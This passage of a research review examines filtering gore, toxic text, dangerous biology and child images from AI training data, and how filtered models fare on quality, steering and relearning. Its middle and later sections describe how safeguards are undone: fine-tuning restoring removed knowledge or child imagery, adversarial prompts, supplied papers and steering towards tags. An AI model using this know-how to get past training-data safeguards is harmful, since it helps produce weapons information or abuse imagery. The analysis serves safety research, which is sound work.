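Restricted output is how often a model drew a restricted subject when asked to, across 5,500 prompts. DPG-Bench and PRISM-Bench measure how well a generator follows detailed prompts, and higher scores are better. The researchers first removed every benchmark prompt that involved a restricted subject, so the safe-only model did not lose points for failing to draw a dog. Its lower scores therefore show that it became worse at drawing subjects that remained in its training data. In the published examples, it often drew the wrong number of objects or combined them incorrectly.

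The share of the lost quality that the branched model recovers is its gain over the safe-only model divided by the gap between the safe-only and full models:

- DPG-Bench: (82.31 − 79.30) / (84.21 − 79.30) ≈ 61%
- PRISM-Bench: (5.02 − 4.79) / (5.59 − 4.79) ≈ 29%

The same calculation for restricted output gives (56.42 − 13.29) / (56.42 − 5.87), so the branched model keeps about 85% of the suppression. It still produced restricted subjects more than twice as often as the safe-only model. A developer mainly worried about gore might not accept that increase to gain three points on DPG-Bench.

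The restricted-output rates also depend on a strict judge, which Rajan and colleagues instructed to reject any subject that looked malformed or badly drawn. A model that draws worse therefore gets a lower rate, so some of the safe-only model's apparent safety may come from its poorer drawing. This rule would work badly for graphic violence, because a badly drawn picture of an injured body can still be gory.

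### Bronze dogs

A test on ImageNet shows more directly how models apply what they learn from restricted images to permitted ones. Rajan and colleagues treated 131 classes, nearly all of them dogs and their wild relatives, as safe and the other 869 as unsafe. They chose ten materials, including bronze, moss and ceramic, that were common in the unsafe images but rare in the dog pictures, and asked each model to draw dogs made of them. They scored each picture only on how well the object's identity and material matched those in a picture Qwen-Image had made from the same request.

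The full model scored 0.7705, the safe-only model 0.6890 and the branched model 0.7404, so the branched model recovered about 63% of what the safe-only model had lost. It had apparently learned what bronze looks like from objects such as teapots and could apply that to a poodle. This result is the best support in these experiments for the claim that a generator learns something useful about permitted images from unwanted ones.

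The researchers then changed only which part of the caption mentioned the material. When the shared branch received the word "bronze", the score was 0.7112. When the removable branch received it instead, the score was 0.6814. Both models trained on the same images, so the difference cannot come from the amount of data. It suggests that the benefit came from learning about the material itself. (The first version scored lower here than in the main test, so the settings probably differed and these two scores are not comparable with the safe-only model's 0.6890.)

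Gore would be harder to split in this way. A bronze teapot divides into a material to keep and an object to remove, but in a photograph of an open wound the useful part and the unwanted part may be the same, since both concern what lies under the skin. If the shared caption mentions exposed muscle, the model can still draw it after the developer removes the unsafe branch, but if only the removable caption mentions it, the model may lose that anatomical knowledge too. The method could still preserve what the model learns from such a photograph about light or camera angles, though it can also learn that from harmless pictures.

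### Fewer images or less variety

Removing 38% of a dataset leaves a model with fewer images and fewer subjects, and either could make it worse. Rajan and colleagues attribute the loss to reduced variety. To test whether their branched model did better only because it had more parameters, they enlarged the safe-only ImageNet model to almost the same size. Its FID (lower is better) rose from 8.23 to 8.46, compared with 7.32 for the branched model, so extra size does not explain the difference.

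But they did not train a model on the same dataset after removing equally many images at random. Without that control, nobody can tell how much of the loss on CC12M came from having fewer images and how much from having fewer subjects. Mayilvahanan and colleagues did include such a control, but for CLIP, and they found no loss on the images that remained. Their result may differ because they replaced the missing drawings with more photographs, while the images removed from the safe-only generator's training data were not replaced.

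One reason to suspect that variety matters more than numbers here comes from Friedrich and colleagues, who trained a generator on a random million of their 7.94 million images. Its FID was slightly better than with the whole dataset (26.3 compared with 27.9), and its pictures matched their captions equally well. If removing 87% of the images at random did no measurable harm, removing 38% at random would probably not do much either. But their generator was trained on AI-generated pictures, and they did not use DPG-Bench or PRISM-Bench, which might be more sensitive to the number of images.

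The other reason comes from a second split of ImageNet, in which Rajan and colleagues kept 150 classes chosen at random, a similar amount of data to the 131 dog classes. With one of their two architectures, the safe-only model's FID was 1.6 points worse than the full model's when they kept the dogs, and 10.4 points worse when they kept the random classes. The dog set includes spaniels and terriers as well as poodles, whereas the random set includes the howler monkey but no other monkeys. A model may therefore lose most on a subject when the filter also removes closely related subjects.

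That explanation is tentative. A random set of subjects is more varied than a set of dogs, so it is probably harder to learn from the same number of pictures. With the other architecture, the FID gap again grew, but a score for how well pictures matched their prompts fell by about the same amount in both cases. If the explanation is right, removing gore should do the most harm to pictures of related subjects, such as surgery, first aid and battle scenes, and little harm to anything else.

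### Narrow and wide filters

Filtering clearly reduced quality in one generator experiment but not in the other, though the two experiments used very different filters.

| | Friedrich and colleagues | Rajan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Share of images removed | About 1.2% | About 38% |
| What the filter removed | Images that a safety classifier flagged | Any image showing one of 11 subjects, including jackets and jeans |
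| Source of the images | Image generators | The web |
| Main test of quality | Captions of everyday photographs | Detailed prompts without restricted subjects |
| Measured cost | None | 4.91 points on DPG-Bench and 0.80 on PRISM-Bench |

The wide filter removed about 30 times as large a share of the data, including subjects that appear in many ordinary pictures. Deleting every photograph that contains a child, a jacket or a pair of jeans also removes many street scenes, offices and family gatherings, and with them much of what the dataset shows about how people stand, sit and hold things. This loss probably helps explain why the model became worse at drawing scenes with several objects.

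A filter for graphic violence is much closer to the narrow kind. Violence made up about 0.17% of the images in Friedrich and colleagues' dataset, and even a web collection with ten times that share would lose under 2% of its images to an accurate filter. The model could lose more with a crude filter, which might remove whole subjects such as soldiers or ambulances.

It is unclear where between 1% and 38% removing images starts to lower a model's quality. Friedrich and colleagues could have helped to answer this, because their strictest filter removed 14.7% of the images that LlavaGuard had rated safe. They published the resulting model's unsafe-output rate but no quality scores.

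### What ordinary quality tests miss

An average score over everyday captions can hide a large loss on a rare subject. Suppose that 30 of 30,000 test captions involve an injury, and that filtering halves the score for how well a model's pictures match those captions, from 0.26 to 0.13. The average over all the captions would fall by 0.00013. The averages for the seven models that Friedrich and colleagues trained ranged from 0.256 to 0.261, a spread almost 40 times as large, so a model could become useless for first-aid manuals without any visible change in its average score.

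The FID has a similar weakness, and it did not detect a real loss in an experiment by Friedrich and colleagues. When they cut their dataset from 7.94 million images to 100,000, the FID on everyday captions improved slightly, from 27.9 to 26.5. But another measure, which compares images using features from a different vision model, roughly doubled on their test prompts, from 36.4 to 71.1, and they interpret this as a loss of variety.

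Narrower training can improve results on familiar material. *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026) describes models that answer questions about pictures of objects with various properties. As the researchers reduced the variety of property combinations in the training data, accuracy rose on familiar combinations, because the models had fewer to learn, but fell on new ones. A developer who tested a filtered model only on the kinds of pictures it had trained on could therefore see better scores and miss that the model had become worse at handling new kinds.

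Miscategorized test images can also make the loss look smaller than it is. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found photographs mixed into several standard collections of drawings. On the uncleaned collections, the model that had seen no drawings trailed the one trained on random images by 18.7 percentage points. After cleaning, the gap was 21.8 points. A test of war images would have the same problem if half of them showed parades or were portraits of generals.

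Rajan and colleagues removed restricted prompts from a benchmark, which is the right way to find out whether a model gets worse at other subjects. But this can also remove borderline cases. If they had restricted gore and then dropped every prompt about injury, the benchmark would have had few prompts for pictures of bandaged patients or field hospitals, where a naive model seems most likely to fail.

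None of these experiments removed graphic violence from a generator's training data and then tested it on medical, emergency or war images. The claim that models learn anatomy from gore is therefore plausible but untested here, and the bronze dogs are the closest evidence for it. A direct test would need three small generators: one trained on everything, one trained without graphic violence, and one trained with an equal number of randomly chosen images removed instead. Clinicians could then judge the generators' pictures of surgery, first aid and anatomy without knowing which model made each one. About 300 prompts per model would give a good chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 70% in the share of anatomically correct pictures, so the judging would cost little compared with the training.

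## Experiments with toxic and dangerous text

The strongest evidence for keeping harmful material in training data comes from language models. Researchers have trained them with and without toxic text (insults, threats and obscenity), and with and without dangerous scientific knowledge. The results are mixed. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes evidence that harmful pretraining data sometimes makes a system safer and sometimes makes it less safe.

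### Filtering toxic text in 2023

The first large experiments are now old, and their models were small. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 language models with 1.5 billion parameters each. They scored every document's toxicity from 0 to 1 with an automatic tool called Perspective, removed the documents above a threshold and trained a new model on the rest. They also tried the reverse, removing the least toxic documents. The table gives the results for C4, a collection of web pages, as percentage changes from the model trained on all of C4.

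| Documents removed | Text kept | Toxic output | Recognising toxicity | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic (below 0.06) | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |
| Above 0.95 | 98% | 0.0% | −0.7% | +0.2% |
| Above 0.9 | 95% | −9.0% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |

The strictest filter removed 39% of the text and still left about half of the toxic output. Removing the most toxic 2% of the text had no effect on toxic output, whereas Friedrich and colleagues cut their image generator's unsafe output by a fifth by removing 1.2% of its training images. Perspective scored both the training text and the output, so it could miss the same kinds of toxicity in both. Using LlavaGuard both to filter images and to evaluate output creates the same problem.

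Filtering made the models only slightly worse at recognising toxicity, except under the strictest filter, where the drop was larger. Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned each model on labelled examples before this test. A developer who filters moderately and then trains the model to recognise toxicity may therefore lose little of that ability.

The filters also lowered scores on questions unrelated to toxicity. The researchers caution that this may partly reflect the smaller training sets, but size probably isn't the whole explanation, because removing the least toxic 8% raised the scores. Toxic documents in C4 were about two and a half times as long as the others and rated higher for quality, so the filters may also have removed good writing.

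In the Pile, a different collection, books were the most toxic group of sources and among the most useful. Removing them took out 7% of the text, lowered question-answering scores by 2.7% and reduced toxic output by 6.2%. Removing academic papers took out 13% of the text and slightly raised the scores. Longpre and colleagues conclude that a source's variety can matter more than its size. That is a good reason to keep books, but it doesn't show that their toxic passages made them useful.

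Larger models may benefit more from text that developers usually discard. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri and Duchi (2026) found that large models gain from nominally poor text if they train for long enough. However, their study covered low-quality and irrelevant text, not abusive text.

### Adding posts from a toxic forum

A model trained on more abusive text might produce more of it at first but still be easier to correct. To test this, Li and colleagues trained Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum with very abusive discussions. The 4chan posts made up 0% to 25% of the training text, in steps of 5 percentage points. The amount of C4 stayed the same, so models with more 4chan also trained on more text overall (20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words). The researchers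 trained each version twice.

The added posts did not obviously harm general ability. With equal numbers of training tokens, the model without 4chan data scored 31.2% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and the model with 20% 4chan data scored 32.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so both scores were low, and the exam was a weak test of the posts' effect.

To see how clearly the models represented toxicity, Li and colleagues used probes, simple classifiers that tell toxic from harmless text using only the numbers inside one part of the network. They fitted one to each of a model's 384 attention heads, the units that combine information from different words. In models trained with 25% 4chan text, the probes were on average about one percentage point more accurate than in models trained with none. The average gain was small, but more heads had very accurate probes, which matters because the researchers'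 correction method changes only the 30 heads with the most accurate probes.

### Why a clearer representation makes correction easier

A concept such as toxicity corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of numbers inside a network. If vᵢ is the direction for concept i, with length 1, Li and colleagues define its entanglement as its largest overlap with any other concept:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all j ≠ i.

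Entanglement is 0 if the direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 if it points the same way as one of them or exactly the opposite way. If a network represents N concepts in M dimensions and N is larger than M, at least one pair must overlap by √((N − M) / ((N − 1)M)) or more.

The researchers tested this on a toy network with 12 patterns and 4 dimensions, for which the formula gives 0.43. In practice, the typical entanglement was about 0.8, and it was higher for patterns that were rare in the training data. As the researchers added examples of the rare patterns, the entanglement of those patterns fell towards that of the rest.

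To correct the real model, they used a method called steering. It finds the direction v_t that separates toxic from harmless text and pushes the model's internal numbers x the other way while it writes:

x ← x − α·v_t.

The push also moves x by −α(v_t · vⱼ) along the direction of every other concept j. A push of 10 units shifts an unrelated concept by 8 if its overlap with toxicity is 0.8, but by only 2 if the overlap is 0.2. With less overlap, the developer can push harder before the writing gets worse. Clearer examples should also make v_t more accurate, so that more of the push acts on toxicity.

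The next table shows how steering affected two of the models. ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts are sets of prompts, and the toxicity scores for the models' continuations run from 0 to 100. Loss measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. Lower is better in every column.

| Training text | Steering | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
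| C4 only | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| C4 only | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| C4 only | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

On ToxiGen, the 4chan model after weak steering was less toxic than the clean model after strong steering, and it predicted ordinary text better. On RealToxicityPrompts, this advantage nearly disappeared at higher strengths. Medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the clean model gave similar toxicity at a similar loss. Li and colleagues fitted their probes to ToxiGen texts, so if the steering directions came from those probes, the ToxiGen results may overstate how well the method works.

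The losses don't fit the explanation very well either. Strong steering raised the loss by 0.61 in the 4chan model and by 0.28 in the clean one, even though better separation should have reduced the side effects of an equal push. The 4chan model did better because each push removed much more toxicity. That suggests the more accurate direction mattered more than the lower entanglement, but the researchers measured entanglement only in the toy network.

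Li and colleagues found that, like steering, direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, worked better after exposure to 4chan. It left the clean model with a ToxiGen score of 38.9 and the 10% model with 27.5. After ordinary fine-tuning on good answers, the difference was much smaller (39.3 and 37.6). They also attacked the strongly steered models with 200 adversarial prompts, which succeeded 46% of the time against the clean model and 38.5% against the 10% model, but a gap of that size could easily be chance.

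### Why more toxic text stops helping

Steering helped most when about 10% of the training data came from 4chan. With more, toxicity after steering rose again, though it stayed below the clean model's. Li and colleagues don't establish why, but their results suggest that past some point, each additional post adds more toxicity than control. In the toy network, extra examples did less to separate a pattern as its frequency approached that of the others. Meanwhile, the unsteered language model kept getting more toxic up to a 4chan share of 20%, so steering of the same strength had more toxicity to correct.

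The best share will probably differ for other models and other kinds of content, and Li and colleagues advise developers to find it by experiment. They tested no share between 0% and 5%, though most real datasets fall in that range.

### Filtering dangerous biology

EleutherAI, working with the UK AI Security Institute, obtained very different results with scientific knowledge. Its researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens and tried to prevent them from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. They tested for this knowledge with fairly harmless questions on related topics.

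The stricter filter removed any document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious terms. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. A more selective version sent the suspicious documents from the final stage to a classifier and removed only 5% of them. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original multiple-choice test, so the researchers removed questions that other models could guess from the options alone. They also used a version that hid the options, on which the filtered models did no better than chance. They found no overall loss of ability outside biology. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, because the filtered ones repeated a little of their remaining text. This made it a better test than the 2023 one of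 whether filtering reduces other abilities.

The filtered models also resisted relearning better than models with safeguards added after training, even after the researchers fine-tuned both for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge in the filtered models at all, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a trained model's internal response to dangerous text.

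In experiments by Friedrich and colleagues on image generators, however, a little fine-tuning on safe pictures eliminated most of the filter's measured benefit. An image generator that gets better at drawing people can also draw a more convincing fight, whereas greater fluency doesn't enable a language model to work out an obscure fact about a virus.

The filtered language models could still answer questions about dangerous information well when the prompt included a summary of a relevant scientific paper. Circuit breaking prevented this, and it worked best in combination with filtering. However, neither safeguard, alone or combined with the other, withstood fine-tuning and a prompt that supplied such information at the same time.

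EleutherAI's researchers also tried to teach the models false biology, expecting this to add protection. It added little and sometimes raised scores on the dangerous questions. The researchers suspect that even false text made the models familiar enough with the subject to help them guess.

### Later tests of filtered knowledge

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) found that filtering became more effective as models got larger, even though a larger model might be expected to learn from the few documents that a filter misses. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, comparing the removal of whole documents with the removal of only the medical words and phrases inside them.

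Removing whole documents left the largest models predicting medical text only as well as an unfiltered model given about a thirtieth of the training. Removing individual tokens instead lowered that fraction to less than 1/7,000, and it did less harm to the models' knowledge of biology. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored about as well as guessing, but they did not get noticeably worse at other subjects.

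Rathi and Radford also report that the filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did. This counts against the idea that a model must be trained extensively on a subject before it can learn to refuse questions about it. Perhaps the filtered models could pick out medical questions easily because those questions were unlike their training data. For a photograph of a wounded person in a street, an equivalent image filter would ignore only the wound during training and keep the street, rather than remove the whole picture.

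The effects of filtering do not always last, even when the aim is to remove knowledge. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that filtering can be reversed at relatively low cost in the models it studies, which learn from the sequences of building blocks in proteins. The researchers withheld the models and their fine-tuning code because they considered this dangerous. One possible reason filtering can be reversed is that proteins share many patterns, so a model can learn much about the missing ones from the rest. Injured and healthy bodies also have a lot in common, so the result is worrying for anyone who wants to filter out gore.

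### Rewriting harmful text

A third option is to replace harmful text with a version that explains what is wrong with it. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) rated web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on the text after treating it in different ways. Once each model had learned to refuse harmful requests, they fine-tuned it on school mathematics, because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals. They then measured how often attacks made it comply.

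| Pretraining text | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text (score 0) | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten versions of text scored 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals based on text scored 4 or 5 | 25.1% |
| The same, with lessons on why such content is harmful | 20.0% |
| The same, with warning tags in harmful text | 8.4% |

The model trained only on the safest text did worst. Maini and colleagues think it never learned how to respond to unsafe material. But the filtering also removed a lot of other text, and the comparison includes no model trained on a random sample of the same size, so the five-point rise is weak evidence that harmful text was useful in itself. The large improvements came when they added examples of good behaviour. Those examples included thousands of refusals, so the model was trained on the behaviour the test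 measures.

The tags marked harmful passages during pretraining. When the finished model writes, it generates several possible continuations and discards the half with the highest estimated chance of leading to a tag. Adding tags only during later fine-tuning worked much less well, and about 30% of attacks succeeded.

In one of the researchers' examples, the original web page described a souvenir postcard of a 1920 lynching in Duluth, Minnesota. The rewritten version is a conversation in which a child asks about the picture and a parent explains that lynchings were a painful part of the country's history. The conversation makes a moral point that the web page lacked, but its opening omits the place, the date and the fact that people bought such cards as souvenirs. Rewriting is supposed to preserve facts like these, but here it seems to have removed much of the degradation from the description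 of the picture.

Later experiments support adding good examples, though their results differ somewhat on when to add them. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) found the best results when these examples were added at the start of pretraining or a fifth of the way through. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) found a benefit at the very end too. On one test, a measure of refusal erosion was 51.2 after a final 500 million tokens of web text and 35.7 after the same amount of safety text.

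Adding harmless text to the training data can also reduce misalignment. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added documents about AI systems that behave well, and their models' misalignment scores fell from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened the effect but didn't eliminate it.

### Knowledge and tendency

EleutherAI's researchers offer what they describe as speculation to reconcile these results. They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge found in only a small part of the training text. It works badly for general tendencies, such as being abusive or complying with harmful requests, because a model can show them without any specific knowledge. Examples of bad behaviour may help control such tendencies, provided the model also learns to avoid that behaviour.

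Their own tests gave this some support. The filtered models from *Safety Pretraining* didn't consistently resist fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones. But the contrast comes mostly from separate studies that used different attacks and models of different sizes. A better test would filter both toxic text and dangerous knowledge from copies of the same model and attack every copy in the same way.

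The studies also counted different things as failure. Maini and colleagues measured whether models complied, so a filtered model that agreed to explain how to make a weapon and then wrote nonsense could count as a successful attack. EleutherAI measured whether models knew the answer, so it would have counted the filter as working. Some of the apparent conflict may come from this difference and not from how the models learned.

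The distinction is still useful to developers, because it gives them a reason to use narrow filters for particular subjects rather than a single filter for everything unpleasant. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent language model whose developers broadly filtered out sexual or otherwise unsafe content before training and did separate safety training afterwards. They plan to add filters tailored to individual harms.

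### Where wounds, torture and humiliation fall

Drawing a realistic wound mostly requires knowing what wounds look like, so filtering gore out of the training data has a fair chance of making a model worse at it. However, a harmful picture needs much less accuracy than instructions for a weapon. A wrong step can make the instructions useless, while a wound that would not convince a surgeon may still frighten a witness or pass for real in a faked news photograph.

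Relearning may also be easier for gore. EleutherAI's researchers expect an attacker's main obstacle to be getting good data, because their fine-tuning took only about 17 hours on two processors but used texts and questions that had cost over $200,000 to create. Photographs of injuries are easy to find and don't require an expert to produce.

An image generator may need specific examples to depict the injuries in a torture scene, but it learns to depict rooms, ropes and frightened faces from harmless pictures. A detailed prompt can describe how to arrange these elements, much as the scientific summaries gave EleutherAI's models the facts they were missing. Filtering the training data might therefore make the scene less graphic without stopping the model from generating it.

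Generating a humiliating pose is more a matter of the model's tendencies than of its knowledge, because the degradation depends on the relation between the people and requires no special visual knowledge. This fits the finding that removing flagged images did not reduce an image generator's output of hate and humiliation. The developer needs a component that recognises the meaning of the request. That component may well benefit from examples of humiliation, which the developer can keep out of the generator's training data.

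### Could exposure to gore make an image generator easier to correct?

Li and colleagues' argument might also apply to image generators, since they too represent concepts as directions. If a model has seen enough gore to represent it separately, a developer might be able to suppress it without spoiling pictures of surgery or red paint. Researchers could test this directly by training generators on different amounts of gore and then steering them all away from it with equal effort.

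The closest existing result is discouraging. After Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned their generators on safe pictures, the one trained on the most unsafe images was still the worst. But that fine-tuning was meant to improve quality, not safety, and ordinary fine-tuning also made little difference in the text experiments.

The amounts also differ greatly. Li and colleagues got their best results when toxic posts made up 10% of the text, while violence made up about 0.17% of the training images in that image experiment. To reach 10% by adding images, a developer would need more than 60 times as much violent material. The text results therefore support deliberately adding far more of it, and give little support to leaving in the small amount that web data contains. Adding that much would make the objections about consent and about the people who sort the images much more serious.

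Exposure also helps only while steering is applied. Without steering, the 4chan model was more toxic than the clean one, so exposure could make an open-weight generator worse if a user turns steering off.

Rewriting is harder to apply to images. A developer can replace a bare caption with one that explains what happened and why it was wrong, but the generator still trains on the same photograph and learns what the injuries look like. Tags may transfer better. If every violent image had the same marker in its caption, the generator could learn to associate the marker with gore, and the developer could then steer the model away from the marker whenever it makes a picture. Tagging would have the same weakness in an open-weight release, since users could steer towards the marker instead.

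## How a filtered model can still produce or relearn what was removed

Steering and tagging work only on a generator that has learned from violent images. If a developer leaves those images out, the model may still combine harmless things it has learned into a violent scene, and users may later teach it what the filter removed.

### Combining familiar things in new ways

A generator that can draw people, knives, red liquid and expressions of pain has most of what it needs to draw a stabbing, but it may not be able to combine these elements. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023) gives examples from Stable Diffusion 2.1, now an old model, which could draw some things that don't exist but unpredictably failed at others that seemed no harder. When a model is trained on web images, it is difficult to know which combinations were in its training data.

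Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* by training small generators from scratch on pictures of simple shapes. In some tests they asked for combinations missing from the training data, such as a familiar shape paired with a familiar colour for the first time. In others they asked for a size, number or position outside the range the model had seen.

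| Test | In the training data | Requested | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape | 75% of the pairs | The other pairs | 100% for both |
| Colour and number | 75% of the pairs | The other pairs | Colour 99.9%, number 97.4% |
| Size and shape | 75% of the pairs | The other pairs | Size 72.3%, shape 93.7% |
| Size alone | Circles with a radius of 5 to 20 pixels | Smaller and larger circles | 51.5% |
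| Number alone | 2 to 7 circles | 0, 1, 8 or 9 circles | 52.5% |
| Position alone | Circles in a central square | Circles at least 4 pixels outside it | 29.7% |

The models handled most new combinations well but were unreliable outside the range of their training data. They could draw circles up to 4 pixels larger in radius than any they were trained on, but every model failed once the difference reached 7 pixels. Increasing the training set from 10,000 to 80,000 images didn't help. The results for number and position also varied a lot between training runs.

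The models could produce new combinations only if they had seen enough different ones. With a fixed number of images, more pairings of colour and shape improved accuracy, while more pictures of the same pairings did not. When each shape had appeared in about two colours, the models got roughly 40% of the new pairings right, and with six or more colours they got them all right. Web images show people holding, wearing and standing next to many different things, so a filter that removes only violent pictures probably leaves enough variety for a model to generate an attacker holding a knife.

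Coloured shapes on a tiny canvas are very different from photographs, and the models failed to combine shape and number however many combinations they were trained on. *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026) also reports evidence that what a trained generator has learned already includes combinations absent from its training data. However, its tests assume that the model has learned the separate parts.

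If a filter also removes the parts that make up a concept, the model has much less material to build it from. Rajan and colleagues trained an image generator only on pictures of dogs and their wild relatives, then gave it descriptions of other objects without naming them. A classifier recognised the object in 2.8% of the resulting pictures, compared with 32.3% for a model trained on the full dataset.

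*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* describes two older examples. OpenAI trained a version of GLIDE without pictures of people, and its researchers could not get the model to draw anyone. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2 removed only images that a classifier had scored as highly likely to be unsafe for work, and other researchers later found that the model could still produce sexually explicit pictures. A developer could prevent a model from depicting most violence against people by removing all pictures of people from its training data, but few people would want to use that model.

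### Crude violence and accurate injury

It is reasonable to infer from Sethi and colleagues' results that a naive model would draw crude violence more easily than anatomically accurate injury, but none of these experiments tests this. A man lying in a red puddle is a new arrangement of familiar things, while an open fracture is more like a circle far larger than any in the training data.

The difference may be smaller in practice if the filter leaves in images that resemble injuries, such as raw meat. The method in *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* sometimes produced what looked like new parts by blending known ones, and a generator might similarly produce a passable wound by blending meat and skin.

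A developer also has to decide which kinds of violence matter. *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that violence includes bloodshed, gunfights and riots, which look different from one another. A model can draw a gunfight or a riot without showing a damaged body, so even if filtering worked well against gore, it might do little against those.

### Filtering out children

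Child-safety organisations have recommended removing children from datasets that also contain adult sexual content, because a model might combine the two. Cretu and colleagues examined this approach in a study first posted in December 2025. For legal and ethical reasons, they used pictures of children wearing glasses as a harmless stand-in for abuse images. They removed pictures of children from the training data and left in pictures of adults with glasses.

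The researchers first tested more than 20 automated ways to detect children. In a labelled sample of about 10,000 pictures of people, the best one found 93.9% of the pictures with children. But it also flagged 35% of the pictures without children, and nearly two-thirds of the pictures it flagged had no child in them. It combined a vision-language model with a search for child-related words in the captions, which also matched parts of longer words, such as "brat" in "celebration".

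The researchers used this detector to filter two web datasets, CC3M and LAION-Face, and trained generators from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered versions. The generators used the 2022 Stable Diffusion 1 design and an existing text encoder, which the researchers did not retrain. People then judged whether the pictures showed a child wearing glasses and estimated the child's age.

If each picture has a probability r of success, the chance of at least one success in n pictures is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. Cretu and colleagues measured difficulty as the smallest n for which this chance reaches 95%.

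| | CC3M | LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|
| Images before filtering | 2.3 million | 34.3 million |
| Share of child images detected | 93.9% | 87.3% |
| Share of all images removed | 27.2% | 26.7% |
| Child images left (estimate) | 9,800 | 519,000 |
| Pictures needed after filtering | 12 | 9 |
| Extra pictures needed after fine-tuning, compared with the unfiltered model | 1 | 0 |
| Average age of the child, unfiltered model | 7.6 | 7.4 |
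| Average age, filtered model | 15.0 | 15.4 |
| Average age, filtered and fine-tuned model | 11.3 | 9.9 |

An automated search for better prompts reduced the number of pictures needed from the filtered models to 9 and 7. Koltermann (2026), in *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, a summary from Cretu's research institute, reports that filtering added up to about 10 attempts, which would mean the unfiltered CC3M model needed about two. By the formula, a model that needs 12 pictures succeeds about 23% of the time, and one that needs two succeeds at least 78% of the time. The filter therefore made each attempt less than a third as likely to work. That is a large effect, but the filter was still a weak safeguard because a picture takes only seconds to make.

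The filter also made the models draw older children. Their average estimated age roughly doubled to 15, but the researchers still counted the pictures as successes because they defined a child as anyone under 18. Someone who wanted a picture of a young child would therefore have needed more attempts than the table suggests. A violence filter could have a similar effect if the model still drew violent scenes but made them milder or less realistic.

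Fine-tuning the filtered models on 1,000 ordinary pictures of children removed nearly all of the extra difficulty that filtering had added, in under an hour on one graphics processor. The children in the generated images still looked about three years older than those from the unfiltered models. When the researchers instead adapted the models to draw one particular child, filtering made no measurable difference, although this test used few pictures and only five judges.

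Filtering also affected related subjects. Mothers looked older in pictures from the filtered models, and the LAION-Face model became worse at drawing playgrounds, probably because most playgrounds in that dataset had children in them. A standard measure of picture quality showed few significant changes, so a developer relying on it would have missed these problems. A more precise filter fixed some of them and created others. These results fit the earlier suggestion that a violence filter would mainly harm related subjects, such as surgery and first aid.

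### What a child with glasses can show about violence

The stand-in is good evidence that a model can combine a subject its developer tried to remove with one that remains. But glasses don't change a face much, and the number of missed pictures makes it hard to tell how much the models relied on combining things they knew.

Both filtered models still trained on pictures of children because the detector missed so many. These pictures made up about 0.6% of the filtered CC3M data and 2% of the filtered LAION-Face data. In Friedrich and colleagues' image dataset, only about 0.17% of the images were violent before any filtering. A filter that caught 90% of those would leave about 0.017%, or one image in 6,000. If the share of unwanted images matters as much as their experiments suggest, filtering could limit a model's ability to generate gore more than it limited these models' ability to generate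 pictures of children.

A violence filter may also be less effective. Cretu and colleagues tried to remove children, one of the two ingredients of the unwanted picture, but a violence filter mostly removes finished scenes and leaves in the people, weapons and red liquids. The remaining training data may therefore contain more of what a model needs to produce a picture of a shooting than their filtered data contained for a picture of a child.

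Filtering could work better or worse for gore than for images of children. The filter removes wounds, which differ more from healthy skin than children do from adults. A model might be able to draw a child by making an adult smaller and rounder, but no such simple change turns an intact arm into an accurately drawn injury. However, people may accept a badly drawn wound as gore more readily than they accept a badly drawn adult as a child.

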